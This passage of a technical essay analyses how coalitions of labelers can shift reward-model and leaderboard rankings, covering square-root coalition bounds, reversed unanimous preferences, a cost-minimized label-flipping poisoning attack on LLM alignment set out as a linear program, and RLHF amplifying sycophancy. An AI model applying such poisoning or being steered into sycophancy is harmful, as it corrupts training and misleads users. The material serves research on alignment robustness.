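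For three responses, we can find the exact boundary. Force A and B to have the same reward, and fit that shared reward as well as possible. The fitted chance of beating C is then the combined win rate of A and B against C. If A has won more often than this fit predicts, raising A's reward above B's improves the fit. Because the loss is convex, the best fit must then have A on top. Let p_AB be the share of A-B labels that favor A, and so on. After some algebra, A gets the higher reward exactly when

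n_AB × (p_AB − 1/2) + h × (p_AC − p_BC) > 0

where h = n_AC × n_BC / (n_AC + n_BC).

In the worked example, h is 5,000. The first term is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and the second is 5,000 × (−0.1) = −500, which confirms the tie. Even if nobody's preferences change, the developer can make A rank higher by doubling the number of A-B labels, which raises the first term to 1,000, or make B rank higher by halving it, which lowers the first term to 250.

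If the developer fixes the number of comparisons for each pair, this condition is still linear in the label counts. With three responses, unequal sampling therefore moves the boundary but keeps it flat, so the square-root law still applies. With four or more, the boundary is usually curved. If people compare A with C more often than they compare B with C, the ranking of A and B depends on C's reward, which depends nonlinearly on C's results against D.

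### Why a curved boundary should give the same rate

Generalized scoring rules have flat boundaries, so the "too few" half of the law doesn't automatically cover curved ones. But a smooth curve is nearly flat over short distances. Suppose there are n independent labels and A and B tie in expectation. Chance moves the shares of the different labels by about 1/√n. Over that distance, the boundary departs from a flat one by an amount proportional to the distance squared, or about 1/n. Measured in labels, that departure stays roughly constant as n grows, while the random variation grows like √n, so the curvature becomes negligible.

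The same conclusion follows from the rewards themselves. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimates how a Bradley-Terry ranking changes when someone removes, adds or switches a few labels. Its formula divides the gradient of each label's loss by the curvature of the total loss. That curvature is a sum over all n labels, so it grows in proportion to n, and one switched label moves a reward gap by about 1/n. To first order, the effects of switched labels add up, so k of them move the gap by about k/n. Random variation in the labels moves the gap by about 1/√n. The two effects are comparable when k is about √n.

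The "enough" half of the law is better supported, because the proof by Mossel and colleagues doesn't use flat boundaries. If we treat each label as a ballot on a fixed pair, the number of labels that must be switched to put B ahead still stays close to its average. A coalition with enough labels of every kind can then make those switches.

These extensions to unequal sampling are inferences from known results, not published theorems. They assume that the set of responses stays fixed, that each pair's share of the labels converges as n grows, and that the comparisons link all the responses. No published proof of a coalition threshold for reward models seems to exist, even for equal sampling, where the threshold follows almost immediately from the Borda result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists two related questions among its 18 open problems, which are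 how to make learned voting rules robust to coalitions of realistic size and knowledge, and how to keep users and labelers from strategically steering AI models.

The assumption of a fixed set of responses suits some uses of the Bradley-Terry model much better than others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. It gives each model its own score, much as the Borda argument requires. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in just one comparison. If each response had its own freely fitted reward, the gap in every such pair would grow without limit, and nothing would link the rewards in one pair to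 those in another. Developers therefore have to make the responses share parameters, which the Borda proof doesn't allow for.

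## The case that it does not: shared parameters and few labels per comparison

The Borda argument requires that rewards can be set freely and that each pair gets many votes. Real reward models compute all rewards from shared parameters, and most comparisons have one label or a handful. A skeptic can therefore argue that fitting a reward model is too unlike an election for us to learn anything about labelers from theorems about voters.

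### What "n" can mean

The square-root law describes how the coalition threshold grows with n, so whether it applies depends on what n counts. If each comparison is an election, n is the number of labels on that comparison. This is usually one, and whoever gives the label decides the result. With three labels, switching two is always enough to change the result. Developers mostly add data by labeling new comparisons instead of collecting more labels on old ones, so this n doesn't grow with the dataset and the law doesn't apply.

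Counting all N labels in the dataset makes the number of voters large, but the number of candidates then grows with it, while the voting theorems hold the number of candidates fixed. The candidates here are responses, and most appear in only one comparison, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has nearly 200,000 of them, and each new comparison adds two more. The constant in the theorem of Mossel and colleagues depends on the probability of the least likely full ranking, which is at most 1/m! with m candidates. With 200,000 candidates, the theorem's coalition would be vastly larger than the dataset.

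Counting people doesn't make the theorems apply either. HH has only 115 labelers, and they labeled different comparisons, so one person's labels can't replace another's.

What allows N labels to act together is that the comparisons share parameters. In the simplest case, the developer removes the last layer of a trained language model and treats the d numbers it then produces for each response as fixed features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and fitting adjusts only the d weights, written θ. For comparison i, let x_i be the first response's features minus the second's, so that the reward gap is θ·x_i. At the best fit,

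sum over i of x_i × σ(θ·x_i) = sum over i of x_i × w_i

where w_i is 1 if the labeler chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If every response had a feature of its own, this would be the familiar condition that fitted wins equal observed wins. With shared features, the labels affect the rewards only through d weighted totals, and none of those totals belongs to a particular comparison.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

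Under the Borda count, a response that everyone ranks above another always gets the higher score. But in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the best-fitting linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most other convex losses. It holds even if the developer knows every person's full ranking, and even if each person's ranking matches some linear reward exactly.

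A simple case built on their proof has two features and three main responses: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Two thirds of people rank them A, B, C, and the other third rank them C, B, A. The best weights are about 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second, so the rewards are 0.94 for A, 0.47 for B and zero for C.

We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of A and B have slightly less of the first feature, and the copy of C, C′, is at (−ε, 2ε) for some small ε. The larger group values both features equally, so it scores C′ at ε and C at zero. The smaller group wants as little of the first feature as possible, so it also prefers C′. But the near-copies hardly change the best weights, so the fitted reward of C′ is about −0.47ε. The reward model therefore ranks C above C′, although everyone prefers C′.

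*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies one incorrect parameter vector in the published proof, but the theorem still holds once the vector is corrected.

The reversal happens because C and C′ have nearly the same features. Their reward gap is tiny whatever the weights are, so getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. Getting it right would require more weight on the second feature, which would worsen the fit on all the comparisons among A, B, C and their copies. Halpern and colleagues describe the loss as combining two requirements for each comparison, the right order and a wide enough margin. If rewards can be set freely, the developer can meet these requirements separately for different pairs, but shared weights force a compromise.

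*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the weights to a budget. When people disagree, large reward gaps in either direction raise the loss, which limits the size of the weights. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or whose responses have very different features, then have the most influence on how this budget is used. The paper shows that an explicit limit on the weights can produce a reversal even when there is only one person, whose preferences the model could otherwise have matched perfectly.

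A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three people, two of whom agree completely. For degree k, their construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so eight are enough for quadratic rewards. The two camps disagree about every pair except one. The two responses in that pair are close together, at a point where the best polynomial, which the other responses determine, slopes the wrong way. A harder version of the argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

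These theorems choose the responses after fixing the model, so they don't establish how often reversals happen in ordinary data. Nasipuri and colleagues measured this using data from groups of five people who each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward on 768 features. It reversed 2.24 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of the other majority preferences. A linear reward on the same features, fitted by directly penalizing reversals, reversed only 0.44 and 1.72 percent. The features could therefore express nearly all of these preferences, but minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss reversed some of them to fit others better. These rates are for the comparisons used in fitting, so they don't show which reward would rank new responses better.

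The mix of comparisons matters too. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the feature differences all have the same length and their directions are evenly spread. That guarantee can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are evenly spread.

The Borda argument therefore fails for reward models with shared parameters. The square-root law may still hold, because the theorems concern the order that honest labels produce, not how many labels would change it. But they show that the vote on a comparison is a poor guide to how secure the order of its two responses is. A coalition that wants C above C′ faces unanimous opposition, yet the honest labels already produce that order.

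### The cheapest set of switched labels

If labels matter only through d totals, a coalition can look for a way to change those totals with the fewest labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, asked how few labels an attacker must switch to produce a chosen reward function. Their attacker can change labels but not prompts or responses.

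The method starts from an attack that already works. Let t_i be the honest share of labels for the first response in comparison i, and s_i the share after the known attack. The attacker looks for changes z_i that produce the same rewards at the lowest cost:

minimize the sum over i of |z_i|

subject to: sum over i of z_i × x_i = sum over i of (s_i − t_i) × x_i

and 0 ≤ t_i + z_i ≤ 1 for every i

The first constraint keeps the d totals at their values under the known attack, and the second keeps every share between zero and one. Writing each z_i as an increase minus a decrease removes the absolute values and turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve.

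An attacker can switch fewer labels by removing changes that cancel. Suppose the known attack switches one label from A to B and another from B to C. The first switch subtracts A's features from the totals and adds B's, and the second subtracts B's and adds C's. B's features cancel, so switching one label from A to C would have the same effect. In general, a set of changes has no effect if the feature differences, weighted by the changes, add up to zero. With N comparisons and d features, at least N − d independent patterns of change have no effect, and the attacker can remove any of them from the known attack.

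Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost. Their bounds use u, the part of the original changes that the features can register. Formally, u is the projection of the list of changes s_i − t_i onto the space spanned by the d features across the N comparisons. The cost is at least

(sum over i of u_i²) / (largest |u_i|)

If the honest shares all stay between zero and one after adding u, the cost is also at most the sum of |u_i|. Otherwise, the upper bound uses a mixture of u and the original changes. With one label per comparison, every share is zero or one, so the mixture may consist only of the original changes, in which case the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in cost.

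The attack still needed fewer labels in experiments with randomly generated features. One test began by flipping each label with 10 percent probability. The optimized attack needed fewer labels once there were at least about five times as many comparisons as features, and the number it needed stayed below the sum of |u_i|. An attacker can only use whole labels and so must round the solution. With one label per comparison and a large dataset, rounding reduced the attack's effect by only about a tenth.

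A rough calculation explains the factor of five. Projecting a random list of changes onto d of N dimensions leaves a fraction d/N of its squared length on average. For 0.1N random switches, the sum of |u_i| is then about 0.25√(Nd), which is less than 0.1N when N exceeds about 6d. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, roughly 2,500 chosen switches could reproduce the effect of 10,000 random ones. The reduction is large because random switches mostly add noise, whose effect on the totals grows only as √N. In a second test, where the original attack switched labels with a consistent aim, the reduction grew more slowly with dataset size.

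The researchers then tried the method on real language models. They used RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer, to switch 5 percent of the labels. They trained the models by direct preference optimization, which fits a language model to the labels without a separate reward model, and the features changed during training. The table orders the results by the number of comparisons per feature.

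| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Switches saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
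| HH, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in switches grows steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, there was no reduction. Some of the reductions came with a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH, the method cut the number of switches from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the added length fell by half. The results for the Llama models on HH are too noisy to show whether the attack with fewer switches was weaker.

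As long as the features stay fixed, richer features can raise but not lower the minimum amount by which a coalition must change the labels. If training can also change the features, this minimum is much smaller in the worst case. The d constraints are then replaced by one, which is that the label changes, each weighted by the target reward gap for its comparison, must add up to the right total. Kusaka and colleagues call this estimate conservative. When only this constraint is met, the target is one of several reward functions that fit the labels equally well, and training may settle on another.

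The linear program shows that comparisons can still affect each other when each has only one label. The attacker in that program has to reproduce a whole reward function, which means matching d numbers. That is harder than putting B above A, which only requires one reward gap to have the right sign.

### A bound for any training procedure

The best reply to the skeptic drops the comparison with scoring rules and relies on the concentration argument of Mossel and colleagues. That argument assumes that votes are independent and that changing one vote changes the distance to a given outcome by at most one. Both assumptions can hold for labels, however the developer turns them into rewards.

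Fix the N comparisons and the whole training procedure, including its random seed. Let D be the smallest number of labels that someone would have to switch for training to rank B above A. Suppose that if honest people labeled the same comparisons afresh, training would put B ahead with a probability of at least q. Then for any b > 0, D is at most

√N × (√ln(2/q) + b)

with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−2b²). With N = 100,000, q = 0.25 and b = 1.22, this gives about 840. So for at least 95 percent of honestly labeled datasets, there is some set of about 840 labels or fewer, under 1 percent of the total, whose switching puts B ahead. If A also has a probability of at least 0.25, the same holds for putting A ahead. A sharper form of the same inequality lowers the number to about 650, or about 690 for reversing whichever order the honest labels gave.

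This application to reward models is derived from the inequality and is not a published theorem. It answers several of the skeptic's points. One label per comparison is enough. The number of responses can grow with N because it doesn't appear in the bound. The reward model can be a linear function or a large neural network, and the fitted order needn't resemble any voting rule.

The outcome of training has to be close, not the vote on any one comparison. It doesn't have to be very close, because the bound rises slowly as q falls. If honest labels would put B ahead only one time in a million, the bound is still only about 1,600. When A has a fixed lead, q usually shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the bound becomes proportional to N, consistent with a linear threshold.

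If people label consistently across comparisons, their labels aren't independent, but we can treat each person's full set of labels as one vote. The bound is then about 29 of the 115 labelers for HH and about 160 of the 3,603 for Community Alignment.

The bound doesn't show which labels would have to change. In an election, a coalition can supply the needed changes itself because its members' ballots are interchangeable with everyone else's. Labels on different comparisons aren't interchangeable, so the 840 labels may be scattered among people outside the coalition. Even someone who controlled every label might have to retrain the model many times to find the right set.

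### How far one label moves a reward gap

We can estimate which labels matter for a linear reward model. The derivation below uses the first-order approximation that Oyarhoseini and colleagues apply to leaderboards.

Let p_i = σ(θ·x_i) be the fitted chance that the first response wins comparison i. A small change Δ in the weights changes the left-hand side of the fit condition by HΔ, where

H = sum over i of p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

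This d-by-d matrix is the curvature of the total loss. Kusaka and colleagues derive the same expression. Switching label i from the second response to the first adds x_i to the right-hand side, so the weights must change by H⁻¹x_i to make the two sides equal again.

Now take any two responses, and let c be the difference between their features, so that their reward gap is cᵀθ. Switching label i changes this gap by approximately

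a_i = cᵀH⁻¹x_i

upward or downward, depending on the direction of the switch. This is the influence of the label.

A label can influence the order of two responses that the labeler didn't compare. In the example with near-copies, if ε = 0.01, a label comparing A with B has about 20 times as much influence on the order of C and C′ as a label comparing C with C′. A coalition that wanted to restore the unanimous preference would do better to switch labels from A to B than to collect more votes for C′.

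The same numbers show how much the gap varies by chance. If the fitted chances are right, label i has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). The labels are independent, so the gap has a variance of approximately

sum over i of p_i(1 − p_i) a_i²

If every label is a coin toss and all have the same influence, a, the standard deviation of the gap is (a/2)√N, and a coalition can match it by switching √N/2 labels. With 100,000 labels, that is about 158. A coalition needs the same number when 100,000 people label a single comparison, but here each label can belong to a different comparison.

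If the labels have unequal influence, the coalition can switch the most influential ones first. Let T be the total effect of its first k switches. None of the other labels it could usefully switch has an influence greater than T/k, which limits how much they can add to the variance. If the labels are coin tosses, about half of them favor the side the coalition opposes. The limit then implies that about 0.7√N switches are enough to move the gap by one standard deviation, however the influence is distributed.

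Often far fewer switched labels are needed. If 100 of the 100,000 labels have equal influence and the rest have none, the standard deviation is 5a and five switches match it, so the relevant square root is that of 100. Influence could be this concentrated if the two responses differ in a feature that appears in only 100 comparisons, such as being written in a particular language.

### Which half of the law survives

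When the outcome of training is close, some set of labels on the order of √N is still enough to reverse it, but whether a given coalition can do so depends on which labels it holds. Suppose a developer assigns comparisons at random. If all labels have equal influence, a coalition needs to hold about √N of them, or 316 of 100,000, and switch the half that favor the other outcome. If only 100 labels matter, it needs about 10 of those, so it must hold about a tenth of all the labels, or 10,000. Concentrated influence therefore makes reversal easier for a coalition that can choose what it labels and harder for one that can't.

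For linear reward models, the "too few" half holds on the additional condition that R, the ratio of the largest label influence to the root-mean-square influence, stays bounded as N grows. With coin-toss labels, moving the gap by one standard deviation takes at least √N/(2R) switches. If R is at most 10, a coalition facing 100,000 labels must switch at least 16 to move it that far, and this minimum grows as √N.

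Nothing guarantees that it will. In the example with 100 influential labels, R is about 32, and the formula correctly gives five switches. If the developer adds 10 million comparisons in other languages, R grows along with √N, and five switches are still enough to change the order even though the dataset is much larger.

For neural networks whose features change during training, the case for the "too few" half is even weaker. If a network has more parameters than labels, H has no inverse unless the developer adds a penalty or some other restriction. The first-order estimate also assumes that a small change in the labels changes the fit only slightly, but training can settle on quite different parameters after such a change. The concentration bound is consistent with this because it sets a maximum on how many switches a coalition could need, but no minimum. Under the parity rule that Mossel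 and colleagues use as a counterexample, one switch is always enough.

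## Whether a group's labels count most on contested comparisons

A coalition's labels count most on contested comparisons for some of its possible aims, but not for all of them. When the outcome of training is close, a small set of switched labels can reverse it, but the bound that establishes this doesn't identify the labels. They may belong to contested comparisons. Xia quotes Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that in large elections "each voter's influence is very small", but near ties are an exception. One can infer from this that an organized group of labelers might have the most leverage where honest labelers would split almost evenly. Nobody seems to have defended this inference in print for reward models.

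### The case for near ties

Suppose 1,000 people label one comparison between A and B, and the developer can set the reward gap for that pair freely. If honest labelers are evenly split, the coin-toss arithmetic implies that switching about 16 labels erases a typical chance lead. If 950 of the 1,000 prefer A, a tie requires 450 switches, almost 30 times as many.

In best-of-N sampling, developers use a reward model to pick the best of N responses, so only the order of the rewards matters. Suppose the language model produces A and B equally often and N is four. If A has the higher reward, the developer gets B only when all four responses are B, which happens 6 percent of the time. If B has the higher reward, the developer gets B 94 percent of the time. Switching 16 labels on the near tie could therefore change which response the developer almost always gets, while switching 400 on the consensus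 comparison would have no effect.

### How strong optimization magnifies a small gap

Reinforcement learning does respond to the size of the reward gap between A and B, since it ideally multiplies A's starting odds over B by exp(β × gap). If a share p of labelers prefers A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the multiplier is the labelers' odds, p / (1 − p), raised to the power β.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that developers typically use powers between 10 and 100. Their β is the reciprocal of the power, so their values run from 0.1 down to 0.01. If the starting model produces both responses equally often, an 80-20 split among labelers becomes odds of about a million to one at a power of 10.

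The same arithmetic makes near ties unstable. Suppose 510 of 1,000 labelers prefer A, and a coalition switches 20 labels from A to B, so that 510 now favor B. At a power of 10, A's share of the trained system's output falls from 60 to 40 percent. At a power of 100, it falls from 98 to 2 percent.

If developers drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, only the order of the rewards matters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the language model would then produce only the majority's choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with the weak penalties in common use, the model that best meets the training objective tends to concentrate on one kind of response.

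*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports experiments in which the sign of a reward gap predicted how behavior would change. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different set of responses. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

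That experiment didn't involve a coalition or any switched labels. The ideal formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum, which real training only approximates. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers have yet to measure how much a systematic shift in labels changes how actual systems behave after optimization.

### What one switched label does to the gap

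The case against near ties starts from the same single pair. With m labels and a share p for A, switching one label changes p by 1/m. The slope of ln(p / (1 − p)) is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so one switched label moves the reward gap by about

1 / (m × p(1 − p))

Switching a fixed number of labels from A to B moves the reward gap least at an even split and more as the split becomes more lopsided in A's favor. With 1,000 labels, ten switches move the gap by 0.04 at 50-50. At 95-5, they move it by about 0.19, nearly five times as far. The gap depends on the ratio of the two counts, which changes mainly because B's count rises by a fifth, from 50 to 60, while A's falls only from 950 to 940.

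The gap on a lopsided pair also varies more by chance, but not by enough to cancel this advantage. Its standard deviation is about 1 / √(m × p(1 − p)), or 0.06 at 50-50 and 0.15 at 95-5. Moving the gap by one standard deviation takes about 16 switches at 50-50 and 7 at 95-5.

The difference is even larger if we count coalition members instead of switched labels. Suppose the members want to help B but have the same honest preferences as everyone else. On an evenly split comparison, half of them would choose B anyway, so it takes about 32 members to switch 16 labels. On the 95-5 comparison, 19 out of 20 members can switch a label.

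It therefore takes relatively few labels to weaken a consensus, even though it takes many to reverse one. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar pattern when labels are switched at random. The researchers trained reward models on HH after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the comparisons. The average gap between the two rewards shrank steadily as they swapped more. But with 30 percent swapped, one of the models still gave the response people had chosen the higher reward more than 61 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to chance only at 50 percent. For a single freely fitted pair, swapping 30 percent of the labels at random turns a 95-5 split into 68-32. The gap falls from 2.94 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward.

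Whether a weaker consensus matters depends on β. In the table, a coalition switches 20 of 1,000 labels from A to B, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. The last three columns show how many percentage points B's share of the trained system's output increases.

| Labels for A, before and after | Fall in A's lead in reward | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 to 490 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 19.7 |
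| 600 to 580 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 800 to 780 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 2.0 | under 0.001 |
| 950 to 930 | 0.36 | 2.9 | 2.0 | under 0.001 |

At β = 1, the trained system produces A and B in the same proportions as the labels, so switching 20 labels has the same effect at every split. Labels on the consensus comparison affect behavior most when β is below 1. Above 1, labels on the near tie have the most effect, by a wide margin at the strengths developers typically use. At those strengths, the switches still change the gap most on the consensus comparison, but this has almost no effect on what the system produces because B was already extremely rare there and remains so.

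This advantage for near ties assumes that the starting model is equally likely to produce either response. Suppose it produces B a million times as often as A, which is quite possible for two long texts. If 800 of 1,000 labelers prefer A and β is 10, the effect of the labels nearly cancels the starting model's bias toward B, and the trained system would ideally produce A 51 percent of the time. Switching 20 labels lowers that to 24 percent. Behavior is now most sensitive to the labels when four fifths of labelers agree, and an even split would leave A almost as rare as before.

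### Divided labelers can produce large reward gaps

Real reward models often give two responses clearly different rewards even when labelers are evenly split, whereas the argument so far has assumed a reward gap near zero. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the gaps on divided and agreed comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as divided if labelers chose different responses, excluding cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Of the comparisons, 39 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were divided.

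For each dataset, they trained two Bradley-Terry reward models starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one on only the majority's choice for each comparison and the other on every individual label. They tested the models on about 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. The table gives the average fitted probability that the response with the higher reward would win, so 0.5 would mean no gap between the rewards.

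| Type of comparison | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly reported ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly divided | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

"Strongly divided" means that each response had at least one labeler who considered it significantly better. In MultiPref, the models gave these comparisons slightly larger gaps than those the labelers agreed on. Training on every label reduced the gaps for all types of comparison, but it barely separated divided comparisons from agreed ones. Small gaps identified divided comparisons no better than guessing.

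With only three to five labels per comparison, some comparisons are probably in the wrong group by chance, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But this is unlikely to explain all of the similarity, because the models gave noticeably smaller gaps to comparisons that most labelers called a tie.

Shared parameters offer a better explanation. The models had seen no labels for the test comparisons, so those gaps came entirely from people's choices on other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements by hand and found that the most common cause was how long or detailed a response should be, which played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. A reward model that has learned from other comparisons to favor longer answers can give a large gap to a pair that differs mainly in length, even if people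 are evenly split on that pair.

A contested comparison that a coalition targets may therefore have a reward gap far from zero. An average fitted chance of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, and under strong optimization the trained system would almost always produce the favored response. To reverse the ranking of the two responses, the coalition would have to change what the model has learned about length in general.

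Later work has tried to represent disagreement directly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that even when developers train on the exact share of labelers who chose each response, a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards. It can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from a pair that people feel strongly about in opposite directions. A coalition that looked for small gaps would find both kinds of pair.

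### Which votes decide a leaderboard

Leaderboards are a good place to look for the most influential labels, because they use the same Bradley-Terry fit as reward models but give each language model a single score. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Their setup has no coalitions or dishonest voters.

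Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a first-order approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and choose one model in the top k places and one outside them, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the difference between their scores.
3. Select the votes whose removal would do most to close the gap, and add up the estimated effects.
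4. Remove those votes, fit the scores again, and check whether the two models have really changed places.

The last step rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss a small decisive set because some votes have a large effect only when removed together. The size of the set it finds is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest decisive set.

The researchers applied it to Chatbot Arena, to related leaderboards for image questions, web development and search, and to MT-bench, a set of 80 questions designed to distinguish between models. They also included basketball and tennis results for comparison. The table shows how many votes or matches they removed to change first place. The last column, added here, gives the square root of the total.

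| Dataset | Judge | Removed | Total | Percentage removed | Square root of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003 | 240 |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015 | 332 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018 | 223 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094 | 173 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17 | 102 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25 | 156 |
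| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7 | 49 |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 | 278 | 2.2 | 17 |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7 | 58 |

The percentages make small datasets look safer than they are. Tennis appears near the bottom of the table, but removing six matches was enough. Only MT-bench with human judges required removing more than the square root of the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully chosen questions make it more robust. It also compares only six models, so the leaders may be further apart. Each row describes one dataset with its own lead, so the table can't show how the required number grows with dataset size.

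The size of the lead clearly affects how many votes must be dropped to change the leader. When the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes instead of 2. Removing the models in second through fifth place raised the number to 63. In the original ranking, changing which models were in the top three required dropping 29 votes, compared with 3 for the top five and 1 each for the top ten and top twenty.

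It also matters how the removed votes are chosen. Removing a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. Removing a random 1 percent never changed the leader on any other leaderboard or in either sport.

Two versions of GPT-4 competed for first place in Chatbot Arena, but neither of the two decisive votes compared them with each other. In both votes, the same version lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, read both pairs of responses and judged that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer and could easily tell the two apart. These were probably consensus comparisons on which the voter took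 the minority side.

### Removing, adding and switching labels

Upsets are so influential in this experiment partly because the researchers removed votes. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the effect of removing a vote is proportional to the gap between the result and its fitted probability. Removing a strong model's win over a weak one changes little because the fit predicts that result almost exactly, while removing a strong model's loss to a weak one changes much more.

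For the pair with a 950-50 split, removing one of the 950 majority labels moves the gap by 0.001, while removing one of the 50 dissenting labels moves it by 0.020. Switching a label in either direction moves the gap by about 0.021, because it removes a label from one side and adds one to the other.

A coalition of labelers normally adds or switches labels and cannot remove other people's. If it adds labels, it too gains most from upsets. On this pair, one extra vote against the favorite moves the gap about 19 times as far as one for it. If it switches labels, a surprising label has no such advantage over an expected one. On a leaderboard where every model has many votes, switching one of the leader's wins over a weak model should lower the leader's score about as much as switching one of its wins over a close rival.

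The leaderboard results show that votes from lopsided comparisons can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher, including votes from comparisons that involved only one of them. In all the human Chatbot Arena cases, each decisive vote involved at least one of the models that changed places, but often only one. The results don't show that coalitions should always target lopsided comparisons.

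### A close outcome and the labels that move it

The disagreement over near ties mostly disappears once we distinguish the outcome a coalition wants to change from the comparisons it labels. A small coalition can change the outcome only if it is close, but the labels that move that outcome most may come from comparisons that are close, lopsided or on a different subject.

Shapira and colleagues show that when a developer optimizes only weakly, training makes a system agree more often with users' false beliefs if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which average is higher depends on the average log-odds over all comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. A few strong preferences for one kind of response can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for the other.

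In one example, the starting model produces one correcting response and ten agreeing ones equally often. A thousand people compare each agreeing response with the correcting one. Nine of the agreeing responses win by 600 to 400, and the tenth loses by 975 to 25. The nine wins contribute 9 × ln(1.5) = 3.65 to the total log-odds and the loss contributes −ln(39) = −3.66, so the correcting response is slightly ahead.

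The totals are so close that switching one label on the 975-25 comparison puts the agreeing responses ahead. It takes four switches on the 600-400 comparisons, because each one moves the total only about a tenth as far. Strong optimization reverses this, because the highest rewards then dominate the result. The nine responses that win narrowly make the system agree more often whatever happens to the tenth, so labels on the 975-25 comparison have almost no effect.

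In a reward model with shared parameters, a label's influence depends more on the features of its two responses than on how evenly people split between them. If two responses are close in reward because one is longer and the other more accurate, labels that favor longer or shorter responses on unrelated prompts can determine which gets the higher reward.

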